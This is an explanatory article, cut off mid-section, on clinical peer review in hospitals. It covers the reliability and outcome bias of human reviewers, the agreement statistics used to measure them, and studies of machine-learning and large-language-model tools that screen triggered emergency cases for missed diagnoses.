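# Artificial intelligence in clinical peer review and quality assessment

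## What clinical peer review is and how reliable human reviewers are

Clinical peer review is the assessment of a clinician's care by members of the same profession, usually from the patient's record after the event. Hospitals use it to improve care and to decide which treatments and procedures a clinician may carry out there, which US hospitals call the clinician's privileges. It is distinct from the review of journal manuscripts and from insurers' decisions about whether to pay for a treatment. The American Medical Association's *Transparency and Accountability of Hospitals and Hospital Systems* (2024) describes it as self-monitoring, carried out by committees made up mainly of a hospital's own medical staff.

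Vendors and researchers now propose software for several steps of this work. The proposals include large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read a record and answer questions about it. How much this software could help depends partly on how well people do the job without it.

### Who reviews whom

Hospitals set their own rules for peer review. Under Stanford Health Care's *Peer Review and Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE) Policy for Medical Staff* (2025), each clinical service has a care review committee with at least three members of the medical staff, and a hospital-wide Care Improvement Committee supervises these committees. Stanford defines a peer as a practitioner whose competencies equal or exceed those of the person under review. UCSD Health's *Medical Staff Peer Review* (2025) defines a peer more loosely, as someone with expertise that fits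 the question under review, who may come from another specialty. Both hospitals can bring in an outside reviewer, for instance when nobody on the staff has the right expertise. State and federal law gives these proceedings some protection from disclosure and liability.

Reviews start in two main ways. A committee can decide in advance which kinds of event to review, such as deaths or complications, and staff then search for matching cases. A trigger is a recorded event, such as a return to hospital within 72 hours, that marks a case as more likely to contain an error. A person or office can also refer a case for review. At Stanford, referrals come from incident reports, patients and families, regulators, risk managers, other practitioners, and morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss cases that went badly.

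### Routine monitoring, focused monitoring and the single case

In a case review, a reviewer reads one patient's record to judge whether the care was acceptable. US hospital accreditation also requires two kinds of monitoring that cover a clinician's work across many patients.

Ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE) covers every clinician with privileges, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, says in its guidance *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* that the medical staff must review the data at least every 12 months and use them to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke privileges. The data can be counts, such as infection rates after procedures, or qualitative material, such as chart reviews and complaints. Under AdventHealth's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation [OPPE]* (2025), a policy for one hospital,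 the department chair chooses one of three conclusions: the clinician met all thresholds, missed one without a negative trend, or missed one with a negative trend. Routine monitoring continues in the second case, and focused monitoring begins in the third.

Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) is a time-limited review of a clinician's competence to exercise specific privileges. Most of these evaluations are routine. The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* requires one for all new privileges, with no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation. Hospitals may also use FPPE when someone questions whether a practising clinician is safe. At UCSD Health, a single egregious case can trigger one. Stanford's methods include direct observation, chart review, interviews with colleagues and simulation.

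The Joint Commission renumbered the standards for both in January 2026, but its *Accreditation 360* (2025) states that expectations of hospitals had not changed. Many hospitals do not meet them. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) lists the medical staff requirements that surveyors cited most often in 2025, and OPPE requirements ranked second, third and fourth. Surveyors found hospitals using the same generic figures, such as length of stay and completion of records, for anaesthetists, psychiatrists and radiologists. Some hospitals had no objective data and relied on a department chief's opinion.

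### One case from referral to outcome

The following case is invented, and its steps follow Stanford Health Care's policy.

A 61-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with sudden pain between her shoulder blades. The physician finds a normal electrocardiogram and normal heart enzymes, diagnoses a muscle strain and sends her home. Forty-one hours later she returns with a tear in the wall of her aorta. Surgeons save her life, but a stroke leaves her with a permanently weak arm.

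Her return within 72 hours is on the emergency service's list of triggers for review. A quality liaison, who supports the committee, checks the case and passes it to the chair and a second member, who select it for review. If they had not selected it, the other members would have received it on a list with a brief reason for referral, and a majority of them could have called it back for review. The chair assigns the case to an emergency physician who took no part in her care. This reviewer finds that the triage nurse recorded "tearing" pain, a classic description of an aortic tear, and that the treating physician's note does not mention it. The committee invites the treating physician to attend or respond in writing. He explains that his screen did not display the nurse's free-text notes.

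The members now classify what went wrong. Stanford's scheme separates human and team factors, such as critical thinking and communication, from system and process factors, such as policies and technology. By simple majority, the members choose critical thinking from the first group and technology from the second. They could close the case with no further action, refer it to another committee, or refer the physician for possible FPPE. They recommend coaching for the physician and send the display problem to the quality council.

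He receives the outcome in writing and may file comments or appeal. The finding also enters his OPPE data. If this had been his third such finding in a year, and the committee's threshold had been three, the members would have considered FPPE. The policy does not make that step automatic, and the Care Improvement Committee would have had to approve it. Stanford aims to finish routine cases within 120 days of referral. UCSD Health aims for 30 days in routine cases and 90 in complex ones, counting from the day quality staff review the chart.

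### Explicit and implicit review

The reviewer in this case had to check the record for facts, such as whether the patient had an electrocardiogram, and give an informed opinion on questions such as whether the physician should have ordered a scan.

Explicit review compares the record with a list of written criteria. Extracting the facts for this comparison from the record is called chart abstraction. Implicit review relies on the reviewer's own idea of what a reasonable colleague would have done. Structured implicit review is a middle form in which the reviewer answers fixed questions on a rating scale, but the answers are still judgements.

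People are good at explicit review. In *Medical Marijuana Documentation Practices in Patient Electronic Health Records*, reviewers extracted 61 defined variables from each record, and a second reading of 30 records matched the first on 98% of entries. Each record took about 18 minutes on average. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) considered turning all peer review into checklists but thought it impossible for the vast majority of adverse events, because patients, treatments and outcomes combine in too many ways for anyone to write the criteria beforehand. The consequential part of peer review therefore still depends on implicit judgment.

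### The reviewer as a diagnostic test

Forster and colleagues had the useful idea of measuring implicit review the way one measures a blood test, by its sensitivity and specificity. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of bad cases he or she flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable cases he or she passes.

Both figures need a reference standard, a judgement that the tester treats as correct. Peer review has no laboratory result to serve as one, so studies usually use the consensus of several physicians. Forster and colleagues used latent class analysis instead. They assumed that each case belonged to one of two hidden classes, adverse event or not, and calculated the class proportions and reviewer error rates that best fit the observed votes. If most reviewers make the same error, this method will treat it as correct.

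Thirty American and Canadian physicians each read the same 319 summaries of poor outcomes after hospital discharge. They rated how far medical care, rather than the underlying disease, had caused each outcome on a six-point scale, and a rating of four or more counted as an adverse event. This question is narrower than whether the care was acceptable, and the physicians read summaries rather than full charts, so the results apply only roughly to committee work.

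The most lenient reviewer called 7% of the cases adverse events, and the harshest called 68%. The reviewers' estimated sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.93 and their specificity from 0.50 to 0.98. All 30 agreed that the disease was to blame in seven cases, but they never unanimously blamed the care. Years since graduation, experience of peer review and past involvement in litigation did not predict how harshly a physician rated, although a sample of 30 could easily miss a modest effect.

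For the doctor under review, the important number is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really are bad. It depends heavily on how common bad cases are. The average reviewer in this study had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83, and the model estimated that about 46% of cases were true adverse events, so about 77% of one reviewer's flags would be right. If the same reviewer saw 1,000 cases of which only 50 were bad, the reviewer would catch 32 bad cases but also flag about 162 of the 950 good ones, and only about one flag in six would be right.

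Using more reviewers makes the judgment more reliable. Forster and colleagues calculated that, for their mix of cases, a hospital would need three reviewers to agree that an adverse event had occurred to be 95% sure that it had. If adverse events made up 5% of cases, three reviewers who agreed that one had occurred would have only about a 74% chance of being right, even assuming that they make mistakes independently.

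Many machine tools give each case a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a case is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on how common bad cases are, so a tool with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare.

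### Measuring agreement

Where no reference standard exists, researchers usually ask how often two reviewers agree. Raw agreement flatters them when errors are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Chance-corrected statistics try to allow for this. Suppose that two reviewers read the same 100 cases:

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
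| Reviewer A flags | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer A passes | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 cases, so raw agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both then apply the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in what they count as chance. For kappa, chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each flagged cases at random but at his or her usual rate. Both would flag a case 0.06 × 0.06 of the time and both would pass it 0.94 × 0.94 of the time, for a total of 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. On the usual scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, researchers would call that only "fair".

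AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of cases flagged. Here, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, and AC1 is about 0.91, which counts as "almost perfect".

Kappa and AC1 differ here only because flags are rare. As flags become rarer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1. That leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so a handful of disagreements lowers the score sharply. AC1's estimate falls towards 0, so the 90 easy passes count almost in full as real agreement. Statisticians recommend AC1 for rare outcomes because kappa can look absurdly low, but AC1 can be high even for a reviewer who never flags anything. A program that passed every case without reading it would have a raw agreement of 94% with Reviewer A, a kappa of exactly 0 and an AC1 of about 0.94, which is higher than Reviewer B's. It therefore helps to look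 at the flagged cases separately. When one of these two reviewers flags a case, the other flags it only one time in three.

In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two trained internists independently read the records of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals. They used a 13-item form to look for missed opportunities for diagnosis, cases in which the available evidence allowed a correct or timelier diagnosis. They agreed on 86.2% of patients, with an AC1 of 0.84 and a kappa of 0.43. Nearly all of the agreement concerned patients without an error (279). Both reviewers saw an error in 18 patients, and they disagreed about 48. After discussion, the team classed 32 of those 48 as errors, so the reviewers had initially disagreed about most of the errors in the final count.

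### Where reviewers agree and where they do not

Studies of implicit review usually find low agreement between reviewers. In the study by Forster and colleagues, the median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Agreement was 0.97 in the marijuana record study, where reviewers only had to find defined facts.

*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) helps to explain the difference. It covered 313 frail older adults at eight sites, and 180 of their charts each went to two reviewers, who were geriatricians or geriatric nurse practitioners. Five ratings of how patients had fared reached a reliability above 0.40, but no rating of how well clinicians had managed them did. This was partly because some reviewers were harsher than others, and physicians and nurse practitioners differed systematically. Averaging or statistical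 adjustment can correct for those differences, but not for the more basic problem that reviewers could not tell better management from worse in the cases before them.

Peer review is more reliable where medicine has firm evidence about what good care is. *Profiling Quality of Care*, a study in RAND's publication series, concluded that a single structured implicit review is moderately reliable for diabetes and hypertension when the reviewer looks at care over a period of time. It advised more caution for acute, short illnesses. This matters for hospital committees, which often review a few hours of decisions about an acute illness. Reliability looks similar in reviews of other medical work. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* tested peer review of reports on patients' ability to work and found a reliability of 0.39 on its main criterion, even with a manual.

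Committees try to settle disagreements through discussion. Discussing a chart brings two reviewers closer to agreement with each other, but it does much less to increase agreement between separate pairs who discuss the same chart. A verdict reached after discussion can therefore seem more reliable than it is.

Few hospitals seem to check whether their peer review is reliable. Edwards (2010), in *The Objective Impact of Clinical Peer Review on Hospital Quality and Safety*, surveyed 296 US hospitals and could not confirm that any of them used reliable methods to measure clinical performance through peer review. The survey is old, and only about a third of eligible hospitals answered. Edwards also runs a consultancy that advises hospitals on improving quality, and argues that most programmes hunt for "bad apples" and neglect the faulty processes behind far more adverse events. In the survey,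 differences in how hospitals organised peer review and in their culture explained up to 18% of the variation in objective measures of quality and safety. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that a peer review programme can do some good even when its individual verdicts are unreliable.

### Outcome bias

Reviewers differ at random, but they also share a tendency to judge a decision more harshly because the patient came to serious harm. This is called outcome bias, and Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) demonstrated it in a classic medical experiment, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*.

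Researchers took 21 anaesthesia cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then divided the original and altered cases at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

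Baron and Hershey (1988) had already found outcome bias in people who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. Their participants rated the thinking behind other people's medical decisions and gambles as better when things turned out well. In real life, a terrible outcome is some evidence that somebody missed something, especially if the record is patchy, but that could not justify these ratings. The participants whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, yet they had counted them anyway. This suggests that telling reviewers to ignore the outcome will not do much.

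Hiding the outcome from reviewers is a more promising remedy. AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, carries advice that reviewers classifying diagnostic mistakes should not learn how the patient fared. The advice also covers hindsight bias, the related tendency to overestimate how easily one could have seen the answer beforehand. Hiding the outcome is difficult because it is often the reason for the review. Stanford's policy requires that cases be blinded at first, but a reviewer who couldn't see the doctor's name would still see that the patient had a stroke. In the invented case above, a reviewer who believed that the woman had recovered fully might well have called the same muscle-strain diagnosis reasonable.

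Reviewers can also be partial, because committee members are often employees of the hospital and colleagues or competitors of the doctor under review. The American Medical Association describes "bad-faith" reviews that pursue a personal vendetta, serve a financial interest or punish a whistleblower, and says new or independent doctors are easier targets. It cites court cases and anecdotes but does not estimate how often such reviews happen.

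### What machine tools are supposed to add

The argument for machine tools is that they would cover more cases, work faster, and judge more consistently and impartially. *Integrating AI into physician OPPE*, an article by Vizient, which sells services to hospitals, makes a version of each claim but contains no measurements to support any of them.

Vizient promises that algorithms can search health records, clinical notes and patient feedback and find patterns that manual review misses. A committee that sees only the cases flagged by triggers or referrals does leave most care unreviewed. Vizient also promises that automatic collection and analysis will save time and staff. This is plausible because fact-finding alone takes 18 minutes a chart, provided that checking the algorithms' output does not use up the time saved.

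The article describes consistency as accuracy and "objective and data-driven assessments". A single standard for everyone is appealing given the spread that Forster and colleagues found, from 7% of cases to 68%. But a tool can be consistently wrong, and its error would then affect the reviews of every doctor in the hospital. Vizient says the algorithms are impartial only if they are free from bias, which takes careful design and testing. Software can also have outcome bias, because a program that reads the whole chart also reads how the patient fared.

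These claims are hard to test because the reference standard is usually a panel of physicians. If panel members would often disagree with each other, then when a tool's judgment differs from the panel's, either could be wrong, and the tool's score alone doesn't show which.

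## Choosing which cases to review

In the invented case, the woman with the aortic tear came to the committee's attention because she returned to the same hospital within 72 hours. If she had gone to another hospital or died at home, the emergency service might never have looked again at her first visit. A hospital can review only a small fraction of its records, so how it picks them determines which errors it can find and which doctors it examines.

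### Referral, random sampling and triggers

Referral depends on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to report it. Early research on diagnostic error had a similar limitation. According to the review *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, this research drew on malpractice claims and on cases that hospital quality programmes had already identified, which tended to involve the worst harm.

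With random sampling, the choice of cases doesn't depend on what people report. *Using LLMs to identify opportunities to improve diagnostic processes* (2025), a funding proposal from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a team that draws ten cases a month at random from medical patients who died, moved to intensive care or needed a rapid response team. Two physicians review each case, and they have found a diagnostic error in 12% of these patients. At that rate, the team would find about 14 errors in 120 cases a year. That is enough to show which kinds of error recur, but rarely enough for a hospital to learn much about any one doctor.

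According to *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, an emergency department may see 100,000 patients a year, too many for experts to follow up. Even at five minutes a chart, reading them all would take about 8,300 hours. Triggers reduce the number of cases to review, and because they are recorded events, a database query can find every case that meets one.

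In the traditional version, a nurse reads records for triggers and a physician checks the records the nurse picks out. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of this method and found that 66 did not report how often a trigger correctly identified an adverse event. For the most widely used set, the Global Trigger Tool, the average positive predictive value was 54.5% in the studies that reported it. This figure includes harm that nobody could have prevented, so the value for preventable harm alone would be lower.

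### Why most triggered cases contain no error

Triggers for diagnostic error have much lower yields. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2025) covered 124,053 consecutive visits to one academic emergency department, of which 5,791 met a trigger. Diagnostic errors occurred in 5.2% of patients who returned and were admitted within ten days, 8.2% of those who moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours, and 6.5% of those who died within 24 hours of admission.

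The yield is low because a trigger records that something went badly for the patient, and most such events have causes other than poor care. *Predicting high-risk return at emergency department presentation* lists several reasons for a return within 72 hours. The disease may have progressed naturally, the patient may have had no local doctor, or the second visit may not have been for an emergency. A patient with early appendicitis, for example, can have no signs that justify a scan at the first visit but obvious signs the next day.

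Narrower triggers do better. Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, searched national records from the US Veterans Affairs health system for patients with risk factors for stroke who went to an emergency department with dizziness, were sent home, and were in hospital with a stroke or "mini-stroke" within 30 days. Reviewers found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 39 of 82 such records (48%). But this trigger finds only one kind of mistake, and a hospital would need dozens like it to cover an emergency department.

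### Machine learning before language models

Zimolzak and colleagues then tried to improve their triggers with machine learning. They gave a program about 150 items per patient, such as laboratory results, vital signs and visit times, and trained it to separate the real misses from the rest. For dizziness, the program flagged 39 records and was right about 36, which raised the yield from 48% to 92%. For a second trigger, abdominal pain with an abnormal temperature, the yield rose from 30% to 93%.

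These figures are probably far too good. The researchers had so few reviewed records that they had to pool the training cases with the test cases, and a program can do very well on cases it was trained on. They also used only records in which the answer was clear.

In *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers*, between 82% and 100% of the programs' flags were right when half of the test cases contained errors, but between 0% and 16% were right when errors were as rare as they are in practice.

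Rarity lowers the share of correct flags for programs just as it does for human reviewers, and a short formula explains most of the drop:

odds that a flagged case is bad = odds before the screen × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

If a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, a flag makes the odds that a case contains an error nine times as high. In a test set where half the cases contain errors, 90% of the program's flags are correct. That figure falls to about 36% if 6% of cases contain errors, and to about 8% if 1% do.

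Even a very accurate tool can raise mostly false flags when the event it looks for is rare. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a test in which a language model detected side effects of cancer treatment with a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, yet only about 15% of its flags were right. At that accuracy, a 15% rate of correct flags implies that the side effects occurred in roughly 1% of encounters.

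Another early approach used the words in clinical notes. In *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model on word frequencies in the notes of 1,704 inpatients. Case reviewers had found diagnostic errors in 7.4% of these patients. The model's area under the curve was 0.885, and 24% of the patients it flagged had an error, about three times the rate in the whole group. Using it would save reviewers a good deal of reading, though most flagged patients would still have no error.

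### How a language model screens a case

A large language model can read the notes as prose, and it needs no training on a hospital's own past reviews. It screens the cases that a trigger flags before a physician reviews them. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of this arrangement on real emergency records, conducted with nine hospitals in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system in the United States.

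Their software assembled the relevant parts of a patient's record and sent them to the model with written instructions. The researchers had adapted the instructions from those for their human reviewers, which drew on Safer Dx, a standard instrument for judging whether a diagnosis went wrong. The model returned a yes or no answer on whether there had been a missed opportunity, a probability, and a written reason.

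A hospital can use the model's yes or no answer, or it can set its own threshold on the probability. A physician then reads only the cases above that threshold. The yes or no answer also depends on a threshold, but one that comes with the model.

### What Marks and colleagues found

The researchers sampled 300 cases from two trigger groups and had 288 left after removing duplicates and miscoded cases. In 191 of them, the emergency department had sent the patient home, and the patient was admitted on a return visit within 72 hours. In the other 97, the patient went from the emergency department to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within 24 hours.

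Two emergency physicians from a group of five independently reviewed each case for missed opportunities for diagnosis, whether or not the patient was harmed. After settling disagreements, they counted 39 missed opportunities, 21 among the returns (11.0%) and 18 among the transfers to intensive care (18.6%).

The two physicians initially agreed on 81.9% of cases, so they disagreed on about 52 cases, more than the number of misses in the final count. Some of the models' apparent false alarms may well be cases that one of the physicians had also flagged.

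Six commercial models then screened the same cases with the same instructions. The counts below follow from the percentages that Marks and colleagues published.

| Model | Returns flagged (of 191) | Misses found (of 21) | AUC, returns | Transfers flagged (of 97) | Misses found (of 18) | AUC, transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 18 | 0.73 | 38 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 15 | 0.68 | 15 | 4 | 0.65 |
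| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 10 | 0.69 | 14 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 13 | 0.70 | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 12 | 0.66 | 11 | 6 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38 | 9 | 0.65 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |

On the returns, the models were about equally good at ranking cases from least to most suspicious. Their areas under the curve were close, and the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and the other models were not statistically significant. The models differed mainly in how suspicious a case had to be before they flagged it, so one flagged 93 cases and another 38.

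None of the models ranked the returns very well. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 93 of the 191 returns and caught 18 of the 21 misses, while picking 93 at random would catch about 10 on average. Its flag roughly doubled the odds of a miss, from 21:170 to 18:75. For half of the flagged returns to be misses, a flag would have to multiply the odds by about eight.

On the transfers to intensive care, every model caught a smaller share of the misses. Claude Sonnet 4's ranking of these charts was not clearly better than chance. GPT-5's ranking was the best in the study, but its yes or no answers caught only 6 of the 18 misses. With a lower threshold on GPT-5's probabilities, a physician could have skipped 43 of the 97 charts and still caught at least 80% of the misses.

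All of these results are imprecise because there were only 39 misses. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4's sensitivity on the returns runs from 65% to 95%. The researchers wrote and refined their instructions using Claude Sonnet 4 and did not adjust them for the other models, which may be why this older model found more misses than its successors.

### How much reading a screen saves

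Physicians in the study took a median of five minutes to review a case. For the 72-hour returns, the effect of using Claude Sonnet 4's yes or no answers works out as follows:

| | Read every chart | Read only flagged charts |
|---|---|---|
| Charts read | 191 | 93 |
| Reading time | 955 minutes | 465 minutes |
| Misses found | 21 | 18 |
| Minutes per miss found | 45.5 | 25.8 |

The screen saves about eight hours by leaving 98 charts unread, but those charts include three misses. Finding them would take another 490 minutes, or about 163 minutes each. A hospital that has promised to examine every serious mistake would need to spend that time, while one looking for common patterns of error can probably accept the loss.

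Marks and colleagues estimated that the models could save 11.8 of 24 hours across both groups while still catching at least 80% of misses. This is a best case because it uses the model that saved the most time in each group (Claude Sonnet 4 for the returns and GPT-5 for the transfers) and thresholds the researchers chose using the same cases on which they measured the saving. A hospital would have to choose its model and threshold in advance. The estimate also assumes that a flagged chart takes no longer to read than any other, but nobody timed physicians working with the models' output.

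Screening seems to work better when a written definition specifies what counts as a case. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, GPT-4o mini, on surgical site infections, which US hospitals identify using national surveillance definitions. The model caught every infection and cut manual screening by 66%, but it wrongly flagged about three in ten patients who had no infection.

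Eight hours is a small time saving for a hospital, and the greater benefit may be that a screen makes broader triggers practical. *Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis using sequential eTriggers*, an earlier report from the same project, describes a trigger for patients who returned and were admitted within nine days with a condition for which emergency care is especially important. A language model and a set of rules together flagged 110 of 207 such cases. A physician reviewed a sample of 40 without knowing the program's answers, and the results suggested that 45% of the flagged cases and none of the unflagged cases involved a missed opportunity for diagnosis. That yield is much higher than the older triggers gave, but 40 cases are too few to rule out misses among the unflagged ones.

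A hospital can widen its screening only so far. If Claude Sonnet 4 screened all 100,000 visits to a busy emergency department and wrongly flagged good cases at the same rate as it did among the returns, physicians would have about 44,000 charts to read. It would probably do better on routine visits, where less has gone wrong, but its error rate would have to be far lower before a hospital could do without triggers.

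### Why agreement with physicians is misleading

Marks and colleagues also measured each model's agreement with individual physicians using Gwet's AC1, the chance-corrected statistic that can be high when flags are rare. GPT-5 mini agreed most, with an average AC1 of 0.75, close to the average of 0.78 among the physicians themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed least, at 0.31.

Yet GPT-5 mini, the most physician-like model, found the fewest misses, 10 of 39, compared with 28 for Claude Sonnet 4.

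This is because 249 of the 288 cases contained no miss, and a model that usually answers "no" agrees with the physicians on nearly all of those. The table compares both models, and a hypothetical program that never flags anything, with the physicians' final verdicts. The table's AC1 values differ slightly from the published ones, which compare the models with individual physicians.

| | Cases flagged | Misses found (of 39) | Raw agreement | AC1 |
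|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 131 | 28 | 60% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41 | 10 | 79% | 0.73 |
| Program that never flags | 0 | 0 | 86% | 0.85 |

The useless program scores highest, but its Cohen's kappa would be 0, compared with 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.13 for GPT-5 mini. Both models' values are poor, which more fairly describes how well their yes or no answers matched the verdicts.

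Agreement also gives every mistake equal weight, but in screening, missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm takes a physician about five minutes to review, whereas an error the screen misses goes unreviewed. Compared with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 would have given physicians 90 more charts to read and found 18 more errors, or 25 minutes of reading per additional error. That is less than the 45.5 minutes per error if physicians read every return.

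Agreement does have some value. Marks and colleagues suggest that it may show whether a model's output is close enough to physicians' own habits for them to use it. A physician who finds nothing wrong in four out of five flagged charts may well stop taking the flags seriously. But agreement is very little help in predicting how many errors the tool will find.

### Newer models and local thresholds

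All six models now have successors. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 300 ambulance charts of children in cardiac arrest. When they asked it directly whether the crew had given too much adrenaline or given it too late, it caught 90% of overdoses and 98% of delays, but 28% of its overdose flags and 34% of its delay flags were wrong. These questions have written cut-offs for dose and time, so the result doesn't measure how well the model would spot a missed diagnosis. The model tended to over-flag, whereas GPT-5 mini under-flagged the emergency cases.

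A model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" can change even when the task stays the same. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single sentence, which contained an error in only one of them. The same model could favor "yes" in one language and "no" in another, and standard scores did not show this. Models could often find the relevant evidence but failed to judge whether it amounted to an error.

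Thresholds also transfer poorly from one set of notes to another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that check AI-written clinical notes for mistakes and omissions. When the researchers moved from constructed test notes to notes from real products, detection and false alarms both rose steeply, and they had to set the thresholds again. The share of real notes with something worth reporting also ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the researchers were.

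A stronger model may well rank cases better, but a hospital would still need to test it on its own records and reset the threshold whenever it changed models. Marks and colleagues recommend a silent trial first, in which the model screens current cases and nobody acts on the results.

### The cases nobody reads

When a hospital reviews only flagged charts, it treats every other case as free of error. This can be unfair to doctors, because the screen catches some kinds of error better than others. Suppose that two emergency physicians each make four diagnostic mistakes in a year, and that three findings would make the committee consider focused monitoring. The first physician's four misdiagnosed patients all return within 72 hours, and the second's all go from a ward to intensive care. At the rates in the study, Claude Sonnet 4 would flag on average 3.4 of the first physician's mistakes and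 2.2 of the second's. The committee would probably consider monitoring the first physician but not the second, although both made the same number of mistakes.

The same thing could happen if a model caught fewer errors in short notes than in detailed ones, or fewer in some groups of patients than in others. A study with 39 misses is too small to detect such differences. Flagging also burdens doctors whose care was fine, since 75 of the 93 returns that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged contained no miss. A quick look by a physician would clear most of them, provided that the flag does not influence the physician.

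The screen also limits what the hospital can learn about its own tool. Reviewers see every false alarm but none of the errors the model overlooked, so their complaints will tend to push the threshold up, and nobody will notice the additional errors that go unflagged. To detect them, the hospital could keep reading a random sample of unflagged charts. In the study, about 3% of the returns that Claude Sonnet 4 passed contained a miss, so a hospital would have to spend nearly three hours reading about 33 of them to expect to find one. If it read 60 and found none, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 5%. Stanford's rule that committee members can call back unselected cases is another safeguard that hospitals could easily adopt.

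Unflagged cases also include good work, which a screen designed only to find misses will not select for review. In their plan for a further study, UCSF researchers note that very few efforts to improve diagnosis have looked at cases where it went well.

It may also draw attention towards individuals. In the earlier report from the Beth Israel Lahey project, people who work on quality improvement rated the model's case summaries 4.1 out of 5 for giving feedback to a clinician, but only 1.4 for improving the system. This is a serious weakness if Edwards is right that most peer review programmes already pay too much attention to "bad apples". In the invented case, a model could have found the word "tearing" in the triage note and flagged that the physician had not mentioned it. But the chart did not show that his screen did not display the nurse's notes, which the committee learned only by asking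 him.

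## Checking charts against written standards

Explicit review only checks the record against written criteria. Hospitals do a great deal of it because government programmes and insurers require them to report how often they complete particular steps of care. Hospitals can also use the results to give individual doctors feedback on their cases, or include them in doctors' routine monitoring.

Checking charts against written standards starts with chart abstraction, the collection of relevant facts from patient records. This looks like the easiest part of quality assessment to automate. Researchers have tested automated abstraction most thoroughly on SEP-1, the US government's measure of whether hospitals completed a set list of steps in treating severe sepsis and septic shock. SEP-1 is a demanding test because its rules are long and partly open to interpretation. Doctors disagree about whether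 care that passes SEP-1 is any better than care that fails it.

### What SEP-1 requires

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs health insurance for older Americans, has collected SEP-1 results since 2015.

An abstractor first decides whether the patient had severe sepsis. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) summarises the criteria: a note that someone suspected infection, at least two general signs of inflammation, and new organ damage, all within six hours of each other. "Time zero" is when the last of these appears, and the time limits for the treatment steps are measured from it.

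| Step | Deadline | Patients who need it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing | 3 hours | All |
| Take blood cultures, before antibiotics | 3 hours | All |
| Give antibiotics | 3 hours | All |
| Give 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight | 3 hours | Those with low blood pressure or a lactate of 4 mmol/L or more |
| Measure lactate again | 6 hours | Those whose first lactate was above 2 mmol/L |
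| Give drugs that raise blood pressure | 6 hours | Those whose pressure stays low after fluids |
| Re-examine the circulation | 6 hours | Those with septic shock |

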